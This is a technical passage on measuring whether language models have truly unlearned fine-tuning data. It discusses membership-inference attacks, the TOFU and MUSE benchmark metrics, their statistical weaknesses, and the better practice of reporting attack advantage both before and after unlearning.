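In the paper that introduced U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of invented private information and 100 false or harmful answers. After 15 passes, the model had memorised all 300. The researchers then made it unlearn one group at a time, either by raising its error on that group or by training it further on the retain set. They fine-tuned 20 models with the extra examples and 20 without, and used 10 of each as shadow models.

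U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private information and the false answers, which is an advantage of more than 0.60. A population attack did much worse, and its results could have suggested that unlearning had worked. For the random strings, further training on the retain set worked best after two passes. It then overshot, and by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate as before unlearning.

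These figures are not strict bounds on $Q$, because the models that supplied the "unseen" cases had not been through unlearning. Part of the advantage may therefore come from general changes that unlearning made to the other models.

RULI measures such changes separately. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, on Wikipedia text, then had them unlearn memorised seven-token sequences. With 60 shadow models, RULI identified up to 54% of the forgotten sequences while mislabelling 1% of unseen ones. That is an advantage of 0.53, so $Q$ is at most about 0.47 in that case, before allowing for sampling error. Accuracy reached 90% in the separate test of unlearned against retrained models. The researchers warn that such attacks may be impractical for the largest models.

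An evaluator can save some training by using the original model to show how a model responds to text it has learned. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) uses this approach to score how completely a model has unlearned each example, so it needs shadow models only to show how a model responds to text it hasn't seen. The paper includes a test on a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on BBC news.

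In all these experiments, "retraining" means repeating the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model. The results are good evidence about deleting fine-tuning data, but little evidence about deleting data the model saw once among billions of other documents.

### Forget quality in TOFU

Two widely used benchmarks from 2024 also rely on fine-tuning to make retraining practical. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning data. The task is to forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 of them, and the reference is a model fine-tuned only on the others.

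For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a *truth ratio*:

$$R(q) = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased right answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}.$$

A low ratio means that the model still favours the right answer. The exponents keep long answers from being penalised for their length. TOFU then compares the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

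$$D = \sup_t |F_{\text{unlearned}}(t) - F_{\text{retrained}}(t)|.$$

This $D$ is itself the advantage of an adversary that distinguishes these two models by applying the best single cutoff to the truth ratio on one random question. But the benchmark reports the test's p-value, called *forget quality*, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

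#### Why a large p-value does not prove indistinguishability

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$ for $n$ questions, which works well when $p$ is small. The table uses the full formula where necessary:

| Authors to forget | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.10 | Gap at which $p = 0.05$ |
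|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The same gap of 0.10 looks nearly perfect with 40 questions but fails the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 with 400. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes a p-value of at least 0.05 to mean that the unlearned model "closely follows" the retrained one, but a large p-value only means that the test did not find a difference.

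An evaluator could instead report $D$ with an upper confidence limit. If the measured gap is 0.05, a standard bound on the error of each distribution gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.20 for 400 questions and 0.52 for 40. Even these limits are too low, because they treat the questions as independent, although the questions come in groups of 20 about the same author.

The truth ratio also ignores most of what a model does. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two quite different language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi, on the same data and got a p-value of 0.90 when comparing their truth ratios on that data. Anyone who could read the two models' answers might still easily tell them apart. Maini and colleagues reasonably present the result as a strength, since the measure ignores differences unrelated to the training data.

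Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found a more serious failure in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They report forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where zero is best. After gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU, a model's score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in their examples it still reproduced the forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased correct answers with the originals, the score was −31.05. Although −5.03 is still a failing score, someone looking only at the improvement would have thought the model had forgotten a good deal.

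Their alternative, FADE, lets both models write answers and checks how probable each model finds the other's:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{retrained}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{retrained}}(x)}{P_{\text{unlearned}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{unlearned}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{unlearned}}(x)}{P_{\text{retrained}}(x)}\right].$$

They sample 100 answers per question. Some methods with nearly perfect forget quality left the model further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. Unlike a p-value, FADE also limits an adversary's advantage. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance between the two models' answers to a question is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\text{FADE}}$. If the true FADE is 0.04, an adversary who sees one answer therefore has an advantage of at most 0.10. The bound covers only the questions tested and the two models compared,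 and computing FADE still requires a retrained model.

### Privacy leakage in MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use a membership attack directly. One of their two tasks is to make a seven-billion-parameter model forget BBC news articles from its fine-tuning data. The attack, Min-K% Prob, looks only at the least probable words in a text, since a model that has trained on the text should find even those fairly likely. The *privacy leakage* score compares the attack's AUC on the unlearned model with its AUC on a retrained one:

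$$\text{PrivLeak} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

In this benchmark, an AUC near 0 means that forgotten articles still look like training data. An AUC near 1 means that they look even less familiar than unseen articles. Both extremes give the articles away, and the target is a score between −5 and 5. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, from which one can work out the others:

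| Treatment | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Usefulness on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −99.8 | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| NPO, with a limit on changes to retained articles | −95.8 | 0.02 | 45.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with training on retained articles | 105.8 | 0.97 | 40.5 |
| Retraining | 0.0 | 0.47 | 55.0 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to assign the forgotten text a lower probability than the original model did. One version hardly changed the attack's success, while the other moved it past the target range. Gradient ascent almost reached that range, but only by destroying the model.

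The second task, forgetting the Harry Potter books, shows how removing examples differs from removing a topic. The retain set included pages from a fan site, so the retrained model still scored 28.9 on questions about the books, compared with 59.4 for the model before unlearning. Gradient ascent scored 0, which is further from the retrained model's score than it needs to be, though a developer who wants the model to know nothing about Harry Potter might prefer it.

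Researchers still use the privacy leakage score. *GROM* (August 2026) reported a score of −3.80 on the news task, well inside the target range. But the score relies on Min-K% Prob, which is a population attack, so a per-example attack might still succeed. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that Min-K% Prob results can vary widely between random samples of text, so a single score near zero is weak evidence of unlearning.

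The benchmark can detect failure because its attack is almost perfect on the untouched fine-tuned model. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, however, the same attack had an AUC of only 0.521. If its AUC on a retrained model were 0.5, the untouched model would have a privacy leakage score of about −4.2, and a developer could pass the test without unlearning anything.

### Reporting the advantage before and after unlearning

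An evaluator can guard against this by attacking both the original and the unlearned model on the same examples and reporting both advantages. A per-example attack needs to be fitted separately to trained and unlearned models, because one fitted only to trained models can miss the signs of unlearning.

| Advantage before | Advantage after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Unlearning removed most of what this attack detects |
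| 0.60 | 0.55 | Unlearning had little effect |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | No conclusion |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | Unlearning made the examples easier to identify |

If the first number is near zero, a low second number is not evidence of forgetting. A high second number is still evidence against forgetting, because any working attack gives an upper bound on $Q$.

Any threshold for *near zero* has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen texts, the difference between two independently measured advantages has a standard error of up to 0.032, so a drop from 0.08 to 0.04 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 2,500 texts in each group, and variation between training runs adds further error.

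*UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, reports that its attack on ImageNet gave the same results for the original and unlearned models. It concludes that there is little evidence that unlearning increases leakage. That is fair for this attack, but unchanged results cannot show that the models forgot anything.

When the first advantage is too small, the evaluator can try to raise it by pooling texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference does work on language models if the attacker has many documents that were either all in the training data or all absent. Suppose each text gives the attack an advantage of 0.08, as in the best result for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, pooling 100 texts would give an advantage of about 0.70. A correlation of 0.01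 between every pair of scores would reduce this to about 0.54. Pooling also magnifies the effect of any difference in date or style between the forgotten and unseen texts, so a random held-out sample becomes even more important.

A developer who is still preparing the training data can also plant test examples. They can write 2,000 similar texts, choose half at random, include those several times in training and later unlearn them. The other half serves as the test set. Repetition should make the advantage before unlearning large enough for a later drop to be informative. However, the result applies most directly to the planted texts, and a method that removes them may work differently on text the model saw only once.
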